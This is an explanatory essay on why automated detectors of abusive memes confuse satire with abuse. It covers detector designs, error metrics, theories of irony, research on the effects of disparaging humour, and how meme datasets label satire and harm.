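# Satire, sarcasm and abuse in memes: why automated detectors confuse them

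## Memes, satire, abuse and how automated detectors read them

Automated abuse detectors are programs that identify online content a platform may want to remove. They have particular trouble with memes, which here means images with text on or beside them that people share online and usually build on a reused template. Many memes are ironic, which leads detectors to flag satire that mocks prejudice and to miss real abuse presented as a joke.

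Two invented memes show the difficulty. They share a photograph of a man asleep on a sofa during the day and the top line "Foreigners don't want to work," and differ only in the line below it. The first adds "Gary, on his third nap since lunch." The second adds "Here's one now, on your taxes." In the first meme, Gary is the person complaining about foreigners, and the joke is on him. In the second, the sleeping man is the foreigner, and the stereotype is meant seriously.

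### Satire, sarcasm and abuse

Shifman (2013), in *Memes in a Digital World*, defines internet memes more broadly, as units of popular culture that users pass around, copy and alter. She separates three things a user can copy from a meme: its content (the ideas), its form (what we see or hear) and its stance (how the person posting it positions themselves towards the text and the audience). The two sofa memes share a form and most of their content but differ in stance, which no single word or object in either meme makes explicit.

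Memes use several kinds of non-literal speech. Irony, the broadest, is a gap between what the words literally mean and what the speaker means. Sarcasm is saying one thing to convey a contrary, usually critical, meaning, as when someone says "nice parking" about a car straddling two bays. Parody imitates the style of a person, work or genre for comic or critical effect. Satire uses ridicule or exaggeration to criticise a person, group, institution or idea, and often draws on irony, sarcasm or parody.

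Declercq (2018), in *A Definition of Satire (And Why a Definition Matters)*, argues that satire must aim both to critique and to entertain. By critique he means committed moral opposition to a target, backed by some analysis of what is socially wrong with it. This definition depends on a work's purpose, not its merit, so a work can be both satire and abuse. One of his examples is *Die Brennessel*, the Nazis' antisemitic satire magazine. The satire a detector should leave alone is the kind that attacks prejudice, like the Gary meme.

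Abuse covers hateful, misogynistic, harassing or otherwise harmful content. Disparagement humour, which belittles a person or group, overlaps with abuse but also includes fairly mild teasing. Implicit abuse contains no slur or open threat, so the reader has to infer the attack, as in the meme about taxes. Counterspeech answers or condemns abuse, often by repeating its words or images. For example, a parent might post a photograph of a slur painted on a school wall with the caption "my daughter walked past this today".

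"Hateful" has a narrower meaning than "abusive". The definition in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) has shaped much of the research. The paper introduced a dataset of 10,000 memes, built at Facebook, which *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) describes as the most widely used benchmark of its kind. It defines a meme as hateful if it attacks people, directly or indirectly, over a characteristic such as race, ethnicity, nationality, immigration status, caste, religion, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or disease. An attack can be violent or dehumanising speech (comparing people to animals, for instance), a statement of inferiority, or a call for exclusion or segregation. Mocking a hate crime also counts as hate speech.

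Attacking an individual, famous or not, is allowed if the attack is not based on one of the listed characteristics. Attacking a group that perpetrates hate, such as a terrorist organisation, is also allowed, but equating that organisation with a race or ethnicity is hateful. The meme about taxes counts as hateful because it calls foreigners inferior, but the Gary meme does not, because it attacks one man for his hypocrisy.

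The clause on hate crime is harder to apply to satire. It covers jokes about the victims of a mosque attack, for example, which might otherwise not count as hateful because they contain no slur or threat. But it does not specify whom the mockery must target, so read literally it also covers a cartoon that ridicules the men who carried out a lynching. The exception for groups that perpetrate hate probably exempts the cartoon, but only for a reader who knows who the men are and applies both rules together. Kiela and colleagues acknowledge that their exceptions can require subtle world knowledge. Other researchers draw the boundary elsewhere. *MOMENTA* (2021), for instance, covers memes with the potential to harm any individual, organisation or community.

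### From image to score

Oriol Sabat, Canton Ferrer and Giro-i-Nieto (2019), in *Hate Speech in Pixels*, built a detector simple enough to follow from end to end:

1. Optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of letters into text, extracts the words from the meme.
2. A language model, BERT, converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers that reflects its context. Averaging these lists gives 768 numbers for the whole text.
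3. An image-recognition network, VGG-16, converts the picture into another 4,096 numbers.
4. The system joins the two lists end to end, making 4,864 numbers.
5. A small neural network turns the combined list into a single hate score.

Whoever runs such a detector then chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every meme that scores above it.

The small network in the last step has to learn from labelled examples. Oriol Sabat and colleagues collected 1,695 "hate" memes through image searches for "racist meme", "jew meme" and "muslim meme", and took 3,325 memes from Reddit as harmless. Labels assigned this way do not record a meme's stance. A meme that ridicules racists could easily come up in a search for "racist meme", and the network would learn it as an example of hate. The detector reached 83 per cent accuracy, against 66 per cent for a program that labels every meme harmless. It did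 almost as well with the picture alone as with picture and text together. The researchers suspected this was partly because of layout, since their hateful memes tended to follow an older visual style.

The first step, reading the text in the image, is error-prone. Breiteneder, Masoudian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning*, ran three OCR tools on memes about COVID-19 and politics. The best tool had a word error rate of 0.52 and the worst 0.81. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the text. Feeding OCR output into the *MOMENTA* detector in place of clean text cut its F1 score (an accuracy measure explained below) from 52.1 to 40.8 out of 100 on a three-way harmfulness task. Such errors could make the sofa memes indistinguishable, since they differ only in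 their second line. Scores on the Hateful Memes dataset don't reflect this problem, because its creators supply the text of each meme along with the image.

How a detector combines image and text matters just as much. The simplest method, late fusion, scores the two separately and averages the results. Both sofa memes contain the same photograph, so the image adds the same amount to each meme's score. Any difference must come from the words, which are scored without any information about the man asleep on the sofa. Late fusion also fails on an example from Kiela and colleagues, "love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk. The sentence and the picture are each harmless on their own, so both scores are low and so is their average. On their test set, late fusion classified 63.2 per cent of memes correctly and a text-only model 62.8 per cent. The best model they tried, which processed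 words and image regions together, reached 69.5 per cent.

More recent detectors often start from CLIP, a pair of encoders trained on captioned images to turn a picture and its matching text into similar lists of numbers. *GatedCLIP* (Guo, Zhang and Zeng, 2026) adds components to CLIP, including one that learns how much weight to give the image and the text of each meme. These raised CLIP's AUROC on Hateful Memes from 0.49 to 0.66. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful meme scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5, so the improved detector still puts about a third of such pairs in the wrong order. The steps of the pipeline are also becoming less separate. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) reports that CLIP's image encoder alone beats its text encoder by a large margin, probably because it can partly read the words inside the picture.

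### One prompt in place of the pipeline

A vision-language model takes an image and text together and answers in text. Herrmann and colleagues describe how the model converts the image into units called visual tokens, places them alongside the text tokens, and runs the whole sequence through a large language model. They prompt the model to label the content "Hateful" or "Neutral", and its answer is the classification. Using a model this way, with instructions but no examples or training for the task, is called zero-shot use. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on labelled examples of the task. *AHA-Memes* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic memes, still includes older designs, comparing text-only, image-only and late-fusion detectors with vision-language models such as GPT-5.

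The prompt can also include a definition of hateful content. Van and Wu (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models*, gave models a version of the Hateful Memes definition and told them to consider the image and text separately and together. They asked for a short explanation, a label, and a probability from 0 to 1 that the meme is hateful. The model reads the meme's text itself, so no OCR step is necessary. However, the prompt omits the original definition's exceptions for individuals and for groups that perpetrate hate. It also moves "mocking hate crime" into the list of protected characteristics, where it makes little sense. A model that followed the prompt exactly would have no stated reason to exempt a meme that attacks a hate group.

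A stated probability can serve as a score with a threshold, as in the older pipeline. *From Shallow Humor to Metaphor* (2025) uses the probability behind a model's prediction to separate explicit memes from subtle ones. When the model returns only a word, there is no visible threshold to adjust, but the wording of the prompt can change how readily the model flags a meme. In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested models on memes in six languages. Prompts in the meme's language tended to make GPT-4o-mini flag slang and aggressive vocabulary even in benign or sarcastic contexts. English prompts avoided many of these false alarms.

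### Counting the errors

A false positive is a harmless meme that the detector flags as abuse, and a false negative is an abusive meme that it misses. The table gives invented counts at three thresholds for a detector that scores 1,000 memes, of which 100 are abusive.

| Threshold | Abusive, flagged | Abusive, passed (false negatives) | Harmless, flagged (false positives) | Harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
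| 0.3 | 80 | 20 | 180 | 720 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 45 | 855 |
| 0.7 | 35 | 65 | 9 | 891 |

Recall is the share of abusive memes that the detector catches. At a threshold of 0.5, it catches 60 out of 100, so recall is 0.60. The false positive rate is the share of harmless memes that it flags, which at the same threshold is 45 out of 900, or 0.05. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 20 more abusive memes but flags 135 more harmless ones. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 flags 36 fewer harmless memes but misses 25 more abusive ones.

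No threshold can classify both a harmless meme and an abusive one correctly if the detector gives the harmless one a higher score. Suppose it gives the Gary meme 0.6, because it mentions both foreigners and a lazy man, and the abusive meme about taxes 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 wrongly flags the Gary meme and misses the one about taxes. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 flags both, and raising it to 0.7 passes both.

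Accuracy, the share of all memes classified correctly, can mislead when abuse is rare. In one dataset that Wang and colleagues used, 13 per cent of the Arabic memes are hateful, so a program that flagged nothing would be 87 per cent accurate. Macro-F1 guards against this by averaging the F1 scores of the two classes, so the rarer class counts as much as the more common one. The F1 score for a class combines recall with precision, the share of the memes placed in that class that belong there. For abuse, it equals twice the number of correctly flagged memes, divided by that doubled number plus the errors of both kinds. At a threshold of 0.5 that is 120 / (120 + 45 + 40), or 0.59. The F1 score for the harmless class is 0.95, so macro-F1 is 0.77. On the Arabic memes, the program that flagged nothing would score about 0.47.

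Detectors with similar overall accuracy can make very different errors. In tests on the Hateful Memes labels, Herrmann and colleagues found 80 per cent accuracy for GPT-5.1, used zero-shot, and 73 per cent for LLaVA-1.6, a much smaller open model that they had fine-tuned. GPT-5.1 flagged 22 per cent of harmless memes and missed 17 per cent of hateful ones, whereas LLaVA flagged only 1 per cent of harmless memes but missed 75 per cent of hateful ones.

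All these measures are calculated as if the labels were correct, but people supply the labels and can disagree. Kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When Herrmann and colleagues had memes labelled for rude or dismissive tone, an expert and a trained non-expert agreed on 71 per cent of them. Kappa was only 0.39, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 52 per cent.

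### Satire flagged and abuse excused

A detector makes a false positive if it flags Gary's sofa meme, and a false negative if it passes the one about taxes as a joke. In 2019, Oriol Sabat and colleagues already listed political satire among the things that machine learning struggled with. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* that the irony, exaggeration and incongruity that make humour work also make harmful content hard to detect, and that overly conservative filters risk censoring legitimate satire.

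Detectors wrongly flag some harmless memes and miss some hateful ones. *Improving Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Exploiting LMM-Generated Knowledge* (2025) describes a harmless, positive meme that a model classed as harmful, possibly because of phrases such as "attacks on our community". Van and Wu give an example in which GPT-4o described a hateful meme in detail but then judged it lighthearted and silly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that Qwen2-7B, a small open model, correctly described the literal content of a meme about a family trip in Mexico but missed the cruel irony that made it hateful.

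People make the second mistake too, sometimes on purpose. Declercq calls the label "satire" a fig leaf for malicious shock humour and cites the British broadcaster Channel 4, which defended a comedian's jokes about a disabled child as satirical comment.

The usual error measures pool satire with every other kind of meme, so they do not show how often either mistake happens. Suppose 50 of the 900 harmless memes in the table are satire, and 40 of the 45 false positives at a threshold of 0.5 are among those 50. The detector's false positive rate would then be 5 per cent overall but 80 per cent on satire.

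## Why satire and abuse can look the same

Satirists who attack prejudice use many of the same stereotypes as the people they attack, and often the same sentences. The difference between satire and abuse may lie entirely outside the image.

### Mismatched pictures and words

Hateful memes often rely on a contradiction between picture and caption, just as sarcastic memes can. When someone posts a photograph of a flooded garden with the caption "Perfect weather for a barbecue," readers recognise the sarcasm because the picture contradicts the words. *Unpacking Hateful Memes*, which introduces a detector called SHIELD, discusses a hateful meme that shows a white police officer and a Black child sharing a friendly handshake, with the caption "good guy police officer, capturing them young". "Capturing" doesn't fit the handshake, and the joke only works if the reader supplies the stereotype that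 Black children are future criminals.

SHIELD checks for this kind of mismatch. One component turns the picture and the caption into two lists of numbers of equal length and multiplies them entry by entry. The products should be larger when the picture and caption agree, and negative when they disagree. A classifier then learns from labelled memes how much weight to give these patterns. The flooded garden meme should produce negative products too. A mismatch is evidence that the words may not be literal, but it doesn't show whom the meme attacks.

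Some irony involves no contradiction of this sort. Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *Irony and relevance*, accept that all irony involves a discrepancy between an idea and the world, but argue that this is not enough to explain verbal irony. In one of their examples, a mother looks at her child's messy room and says that she loves children who keep their rooms clean. She means the sentence literally, and it is true. The irony comes from saying it in front of that room. Abuse can also lack a mismatch. Another meme in *Unpacking Hateful Memes* combines text about Islam, including the words "violent" and "kill", with a picture of a defiant crowd, which reinforces the words.

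### Repeating a view to attack it

A satirist usually has to show a prejudice to mock it. The Gary meme and the abusive meme about taxes both open with the sentence "Foreigners don't want to work". Philosophers would say that the abusive meme uses the sentence and the Gary meme mentions it. Using an expression means saying something with it, while mentioning it means referring to the expression itself. The reference entry *Echoic Use* gives the example of "bank", which a speaker can use to say where someone is going or mention in a remark about the word.

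Sperber and Wilson (1981), in *Irony and the use-mention distinction*, built a theory of irony on this difference. In their theory, an ironic speaker mentions a thought and expresses an attitude towards it, whereas the traditional view was that she says one thing and means the opposite. They call this kind of mention echoing. The thought can be something another person has just said, or a hope that almost everyone shares. Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, describes the ironic speaker as tacitly dissociating herself from the thought she echoes. Quotation marks can signal a mention in writing, but a meme can echo a view without them, as the Gary meme does.

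The theory suggests why satire about prejudice is harder to recognise than sarcasm about the weather. In their 1998 paper, Sperber and Wilson argue that speakers can always echo widely shared hopes and norms, which is why obviously undeserved praise works so well as criticism. But speakers can echo a negative opinion only if the audience can attribute it to someone. Suppose Peter expects John to lose early in a tennis tournament, and John reaches the semi-final. Mary can tease Peter by saying that John was certainly knocked out early. If nobody had expected or wanted John to lose, her remark would not work as irony. Satire about prejudice usually echoes a negative opinion of a group, so its readers need some idea of who holds that opinion.

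A meme may not show what it is mocking. Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984) point out in *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony* that their theory, unlike the traditional one, requires earlier material for the speaker to mention. The Gary meme includes this material, since Gary is both the complainer and the man asleep. Other memes depend on something said elsewhere. If a minister claims refugees live in luxury and someone replies with a photograph of a leaking tent captioned "Room service is excellent," people who heard the minister will see an attack on her. Anyone else could take it as a joke at the refugees' expense, and a detector that receives only the image has no more information than they do.

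Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig offered a rival account in *On the pretense theory of irony* (1984). An ironic speaker pretends to be an injudicious person addressing a gullible audience. The real audience is supposed to see through the act and recognize what the speaker thinks of that person, the gullible audience and the remark. This fits satire in which the author stays in character throughout, such as a poster from a fictional "Committee for a Sensible Village" warning that the new curry house will abolish Christmas. The poster quotes no one and never breaks character, so a detector may take it at face value, as the gullible audience would.

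The echoic theory suggests looking at where the thought came from, and the pretence theory suggests looking for signs of a performance, such as exaggeration. Wilson notes that some researchers have seen the two theories as indistinguishable and that others have proposed hybrids; Popa-Wyatt (2014) develops one such hybrid. These differences matter less for a detector than what the theories share, which is that irony depends on the speaker's attitude to the words. *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers* (Mazzarella and Pouscoulous, 2023) treats recognising that attitude as central to understanding irony.

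Attitudes also come in degrees. Sperber and Wilson reject any clear-cut boundary between ironic and non-ironic remarks, and illustrate this with Mark Antony's speech in *Julius Caesar*, where he repeats that Brutus is an honourable man, more ironically each time. The meaning of the same words changes gradually, and a detector that can only output "satire" or "not satire" has no label for the stages in between.

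### Intent, author and audience

In 2005, during an argument about creationism on a Christian internet forum, a user called Nathan Poe wrote that nobody could parody a creationist without fooling someone, unless the parody included a winking smiley or another obvious sign of humour. People now call this Poe's law and apply it to extreme views in general. It is an adage, not a research finding, and gives no estimate of how many readers a parody will fool. People who mean what they post can also exploit this ambiguity by saying they were being ironic if too many people object.

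Readers also bring different assumptions to the same joke. In *Subversive or sexist*, Coolidge studied subversive humour about gender, which aims to challenge sexist beliefs but can be misread as sexist. He played recorded jokes to 238 people, digitally altering the recordings to change the teller's apparent gender. His results suggest that people higher in hostile sexism (antagonism towards women) are more likely to enjoy disparaging jokes. A meme often gives even less information about its author than a recorded voice does.

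Reposting can change a meme's meaning even when the image stays the same. Suppose the satirist posts the curry house poster on a comedy page to mock the prejudice, and a group that actually wants to keep the restaurant out reposts it in agreement. A detector that uses only the image must give both posts the same score, so it will misclassify one of them at any threshold. The account, the comment posted with the image and the replies could help, but the detectors described so far don't use them.

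The meaning of the "OK" hand gesture changed in a similar way. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan spread a hoax that the gesture was a white power symbol, hoping to provoke people into taking it seriously. Some white supremacists then began using it sincerely. A photograph of someone making the gesture could now show a racist, a person mocking the hoax, or a diver signalling that they are fine.

An individual's intent can shift too. "Irony poisoning" describes people who joke about extreme views so much that they lose track of which ones they hold. The *New York Times* used the term in 2018 in an account of Dirk Denkhaus, a German man who swapped Nazi greetings and racist memes online and later attempted an arson attack on a refugee home. One case can't establish that the jokes changed his beliefs, since he may have held them all along. Still, people may not know whether they are joking, which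 complicates any rule that depends on their intent.

### When the joke is the abuse

A meme posted in an office chat might show a woman opening a board meeting, with the caption "So who's making the sandwiches?" It is a joke, and it also belittles her because she is a woman. Calling it humour doesn't settle whether it is abuse, which is a reason to label tone and content separately. Woodzicka and Ford argue in *A Framework for Thinking about the (not-so-funny) Effects of Sexist Humor* that sexist humour can cause harm partly because it is disguised as "just a joke". Anyone who objects to the sandwich meme risks looking humourless.

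Thomas Ford, a psychologist at Western Carolina University, has studied how such jokes affect the people who hear them. The prejudiced norm theory, which he and Mark Ferguson proposed in 2004, is based on the observation that prejudiced people tend to hold back when those around them disapprove. In their account, people who go along with a joke that belittles a group accept, at least for the moment, that making light of discrimination is all right in that setting. Those who already dislike the group are the most likely to go along, and they then feel freer to act on their dislike. Writing for Medical Xpress (2016), Ford compared norms to a rubber band around acceptable behaviour, which sexist humour stretches.

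Ford and three co-authors published two tests of this in 2008. In the first, men read sexist jokes, serious sexist statements or neutral jokes, then said how much they would donate to a women's organisation. The men's hostile sexism predicted how much they would donate only after they read sexist jokes, according to the abstract reprinted in Discover's *NCBI ROFL*. In the second, men decided how to divide funding cuts among organisations. After sexist humour, more sexist men made larger cuts to a women's organisation than to others, and participants believed that the rest of the group would approve, according to Ford's summary quoted in Live Science's *Study*.

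Ford, Woodzicka and colleagues (2013), in *Sexist Humor and Beliefs that Justify Societal Sexism*, found that men higher in hostile sexism were more accepting of the gender status quo after sexist humour than after neutral humour or serious sexist material.

The experiments most relevant to satire compared jokes about different targets. In the first of three, Ford's team asked 101 non-Muslim Americans to imagine being in a group of shop staff who exchanged anti-Muslim jokes, serious anti-Muslim remarks or neutral jokes. The participants then read about a manager who would not let a Muslim employee serve customers in a burqa, and rated how bad they would feel about themselves if they had done the same.

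After anti-Muslim jokes, more prejudiced participants expected to feel much less bad than less prejudiced ones. The standardised slope between prejudice and bad feeling was −0.63, where 0 would mean no relationship. The slope was −0.17 after serious remarks and −0.07 after neutral jokes, and neither was statistically significant. The evidence for the proposed mechanism was weaker. A separate analysis of the joke group linked prejudice to a belief that others would tolerate the manager's behaviour, but the difference between the groups on that measure was not significant.

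In the second experiment, 205 people played a prison warden and decided how much access prisoners should have to items and privileges such as fresh food, books and visits. More prejudiced participants gave Muslim prisoners less, and this relationship was stronger after anti-Muslim jokes (slope −0.68) than after neutral ones (−0.36). Jokes about terrorists did not make participants harsher towards prisoners who belonged to a terrorist organisation. This may be partly because almost everyone already disliked terrorists intensely, which left little variation to measure. But jokes about terrorists did make the more prejudiced participants harsher towards Muslim prisoners (slope −0.62).

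In the third experiment, 162 white heterosexual students divided $21,600 of budget cuts among four student organisations, believing the university would consider their decisions. Students with more anti-gay prejudice cut a gay organisation's budget more after anti-gay jokes than after neutral jokes or jokes about racists. Jokes about racists did not lead to bigger cuts for an organisation devoted to the advancement of white people. Ford said in Medical Xpress that the effect depends on the social position of the joke's target. He explains that most people already consider hostility to racists acceptable, so there is no norm against it for a joke to weaken, while attitudes to Muslims, gay people and women are more divided and easier to shift.

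A related finding has failed to replicate. In 2013, Manuela Thomae and Tendayi Viki reported that sexist jokes made men high in hostile sexism more likely to say they would behave like the man in a series of date-rape scenarios. *Sexist jokes don't appear to increase rape proclivity among men* (McLatchie and Thomae, 2023) reports two replications with 530 men in total, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. The first used the original jokes and the second used updated ones. Neither reproduced the effect, and in the first the relationship was significant in the opposite direction. Combining the original study with both replications gave a Bayes factor of 0.04, meaning the data were about 25 times more probable if hostile sexism made no difference to the jokes' effect than if it made the predicted difference.

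McLatchie and Thomae acknowledge that they did not check whether participants were paying attention, although excluding those who gave incoherent answers barely changed the results. Unlike participants in the original study, theirs rated the control jokes as fairly sexist, which may have narrowed the contrast between the groups. They leave open whether sexist humour releases prejudice in other ways. Their replications did not test donations, budget cuts or the treatment of Muslims, but they are a reason for caution about those results too. The original rape-proclivity study had 107 participants, and Ford's three experiments on different targets had between 101 and 205. Those three also measured responses to written jokes soon after people read them, which is different from scrolling past memes every day.

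### Three tests for the boundary

One way to tell satire from abuse is by the author's intent. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* treats intent as the key distinction between hateful and satirical memes, with hateful ones meant to spread negative stereotypes or prejudices against a group. The curry house poster is the best case for this test, because its two posts contain the same claims about the same people, and only the purpose of the person posting it explains why one is satire and the other is not. Judging by intent also protects the parent who posts a photograph of a slur on a school wall to condemn it.

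The sandwich meme is a harder case. The colleague who posted it may have wanted to cheer everyone up before a dull meeting. If a good intention were enough, the meme would be acceptable, even though it belittles a woman in front of her coworkers. Intention is also hard to verify, because anyone can claim to have been joking, and a false claim looks the same as a true one.

A second test is based on whom the meme targets and what it says about them, regardless of the author's state of mind. The Hateful Memes definition mostly works this way. The test separates the two sofa memes correctly, and it flags the sandwich meme whatever the colleague intended. It is the most practical of the tests for labelling data because two reviewers who have never met the author can apply it to the same image and compare their answers.

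The curry house poster is its hardest counterexample. Read literally, the poster targets the restaurant's owners as a threat to Christmas, but read as satire, it targets villagers who would say such a thing. A reviewer can't tell from the words alone which reading is right. The obvious way to decide is to ask who made the poster and why, which brings back the question of intent. The exaggeration may help, since few people believe that a restaurant could abolish Christmas, but Poe's law predicts that some readers will still take the poster as sincere.

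The third test is what the meme does to the people it targets. Matamoros-Fernández, Bartolo and Troynar (2023) argue for this approach in *Humour as an online safety issue*. They are concerned with humour that targets historically marginalised people in a way that undermines their assurance of equal status in the community. In their view, such humour can do harm whatever the speaker's intent, and even if the person it targets is not upset. They count people who share a joke as speakers, along with those who create it.

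The test works best on harm that builds up. One sandwich joke may seem trivial, but a woman who hears a version of it at every meeting has good reason to doubt that her colleagues see her as an equal. This can happen without any poster intending it, and a reviewer who looks at one meme at a time may see nothing worth acting on. Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues suggest that responses can include educational material. They don't conclude that platforms should delete every such joke, and they recognise that wrongly removing critical humour also harms society.

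Ford's second experiment is a counterexample, because jokes about terrorists made prejudiced participants treat Muslims worse, even though almost everyone condemns terrorists. Judged by effect alone, a cartoon mocking a terrorist group might count as harmful to Muslims, even if a Muslim cartoonist drew it to protest against that group. Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues partly address this problem, since they want platforms to consider the speaker's social position and whether the context supports or resists oppression. That would favour the cartoonist, but it requires information that the image doesn't contain. Effects also depend on who sees the cartoon, and a detector that scores it before anyone has seen it can only predict them. The failed replications suggest that such predictions are difficult even for psychologists running controlled experiments.

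### Presupposed context and false claims

*Unpacking Hateful Memes* proposes a more precise version of the test based on target and claim, in which a hateful meme combines two features. The first is a presupposed context, meaning that the meme takes for granted who is good and who is bad. The paper takes this idea from the philosopher Teresa Marques, who argues that hate speech presents it as appropriate to take a hostile stance towards a group, such as the view that the group ought to be excluded. The second is a false claim, such as a caption that misdescribes the picture or a stereotype that misleads people about a group. Here the paper draws on the philosopher Íngrid Vendrell Ferran, who argues that malicious and ideological hate often rests on vague or false reasoning.

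Three examples show how the two features are meant to work together. The handshake meme has both because it presents the officer as good and the child as bad, and misrepresents a friendly greeting as an arrest. Another meme uses the same caption with a different picture, which the paper interprets as justified police action against young offenders. This meme also presupposes good and bad sides but makes no false claim, so the paper treats it as a legitimate viewpoint. A third meme falsely describes a volcanic eruption as handing out "baked potatoes", but it has no good or bad group, so the paper classes it as dark humour. A detector that looked only for mismatches could confuse the volcano meme with the handshake meme.

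Satire about prejudice is harder for the account to handle. The Gary meme repeats the claim that foreigners don't want to work, which is a false generalisation and casts foreigners as the bad group. That line has both features, so applying the account literally would make the meme hateful. The curry house poster has the same problem. Counting the features only when a meme endorses them wouldn't solve it, because working out whether the meme does so is the original difficulty. The paper distinguishes hate from satire by intent, but SHIELD has no component that represents intent. Its language model is prompted with "Are there false claims?", and "yes" is a reasonable answer for a meme that repeats a falsehood to mock it.

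SHIELD could still learn not to flag some satire, because its final classifier trains on labelled memes and is not bound to the two-part definition. On the Hateful Memes dataset it reached an AUROC of 0.875, against 0.818 for the best of the earlier detectors in the comparison. The language model component accounts for most of this result, scoring 0.867 on its own. Adding the presupposed-context component raised the score to 0.873, and adding the one that links words to parts of the picture raised it to 0.875. The extra components made a much larger difference on memes about US politics, raising the score from 0.606 to 0.726. The paper gives no separate results for satire, so these figures don't show how often SHIELD mistakes it for hate.

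SHIELD also detected fake news well, with 97.6 per cent accuracy on one dataset. According to the paper, this suggests that the two features are common across social media. The result also means that signals of falsehood and one-sided judgement are not specific to hate, and political satire can be full of both.

Some abuse makes no factual claim. A photograph of a family arriving at an airport might have the caption "Go back." The caption is an order, so it can't be false, and it doesn't misdescribe the picture. Defenders of the account could say that it falsely implies that the family doesn't belong in the country. But if any implied prejudice counts as a false claim, the second feature adds little to the first.

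## How datasets label satire and how far annotators agree

The meaning of a dataset's labels depends on the question its annotators answered. For example, a meme might show a photograph of a white-supremacist march in which one marcher has got his head stuck in a park railing, with the caption "Behold, the master race." The meme repeats a racist boast to ridicule the people who make it, so it is anti-racist satire. Whether a detector would be correct to flag it depends on which dataset's labels are used to judge the detector.

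### Separate labels for humour and offence

In *SemEval-2020 Task 8*, Sharma, Bhageria and colleagues (2020) introduced Memotion, a set of 9,871 English-language memes for a research competition. They downloaded the memes through Google image searches on 52 popular subjects, such as Donald Trump and the Minions. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then rated how funny, sarcastic and offensive each meme was, and whether it was motivational. Five workers rated each meme, and the majority rating became its label. A meme can be both sarcastic and offensive, as the researchers illustrate with a joke about a woman in a hijab at airport security.

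The sarcastic and offensive labels overlap heavily. Workers rated 79 per cent of the memes sarcastic, 64 per cent offensive and 59 per cent both. About three quarters of the sarcastic memes were therefore offensive, compared with a quarter of the others. But the offensive label included memes rated only "slightly" offensive, which made up more than half of the offensive memes. Under 4 per cent of the whole set got the highest rating.

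The ratings may also be unreliable. Workers judged 83 per cent of the motivational memes offensive, compared with half of the rest, though encouraging messages seem unlikely to offend more people. Perhaps some workers gave high ratings to everything, which would also inflate the overlap between sarcasm and offence. Sharma and colleagues report no agreement score that would help to check this.

The best macro-F1 in the competition was 0.52 for sarcasm and 0.53 for offence, only slightly above the roughly 0.50 expected from guessing each label as often as it occurs. These scores don't show whether the models of 2020 were unable to interpret memes or the labels were too inconsistent for them to learn much.

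Shah, Shiwakoti and colleagues (2024), in *MemeCLIP*, also labelled humour and hate separately. Their dataset, PrideMM, contains 5,063 memes, posters and infographics about the LGBTQ+ movement, collected from Facebook, Twitter and Reddit. Five annotators judged the images for hate, humour and stance towards the movement, and identified the target of any hate. Humour included sarcasm and satire, whether light-hearted or insensitive. The annotators had to decide whether the creator meant an image to be funny, regardless of whether they found it funny themselves. This rule keeps their own taste out of the label, but it means they have to guess what the creator intended.

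In the set of 5,063 images, 3,421 (67.6 per cent) were labelled humorous and 2,482 (49.0 per cent) hateful. Shah and colleagues don't report how many were labelled both, but at least 840 must have been (3,421 + 2,482 − 5,063), a third of the hateful images. The true number could be much higher. If humour and hate were unrelated, it would be about 1,680.

Only 1,696 images are labelled as opposing the LGBTQ+ movement, so at least 786 of the hateful ones must be labelled as neutral or supportive in stance. Some of these may be attacks on the movement's opponents. When Shah and colleagues looked for words that distinguish hate against different kinds of target, the top two for communities were "transphobes" and "terfs", a hostile name for feminists who exclude trans women.

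The word list isn't proof, since a meme could use "transphobes" to mock people who use the word. Still, the guidelines do little to keep rude satire from being labelled as hate. Annotators had to separate real hate from strong disagreement that avoids offensive language, and a crude joke about bigots fits neither category.

### Satire as a form of harm

In *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets*, Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) asked the broader question of whether a meme is harmful. They collected 3,544 memes about COVID-19 in a dataset called HarMeme, and annotators labelled each one very harmful, partially harmful or harmless. The victim could be an individual, an organisation, a community or society as a whole. Harm included defamation and damage to public image, and mocking a person or an idea could be enough. An accusation could be harmful even if it was true. One of their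 examples compares CNN and other news outlets to China, implying that they practise censorship. The researchers consider it harmful to the outlets, but neither hateful nor offensive.

Their guidelines state that harm can take the form of sarcasm or political satire. They define sarcasm as praise that is really an insult, usually a malicious one, and satire as the use of irony to expose the vices or follies of a person, group, institution or idea, usually with the aim of correcting them. A satirical meme with that aim can still be labeled harmful. So can a meme that attacks terrorists, because the guidelines include antisocial groups in their definition of "community". The Hateful Memes definition, by contrast, exempts attacks on groups that perpetrate hate.

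*MOMENTA*, written by a team that included several of the same researchers, used a similar scheme for a second dataset, Harm-P, which contains 3,552 memes about US politics. Its guidelines also list satire among the possible forms of harm, but omit the clause about correcting vices. In both projects, the researchers also trained annotators to distinguish harmful content from satirical content. An annotator could reasonably have been unsure whether satire was a possible kind of harm or an alternative to it.

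Much of what Harm-P labels as harmful is mockery of politicians and parties. Of the 1,706 memes with a label for their target, 963 attack individuals, 536 organisations and only 125 communities. Both teams rejected memes that contained cartoons because these are hard for AI systems to interpret, so neither dataset can show how a detector would treat newspaper-style political cartoons, a major form of political satire.

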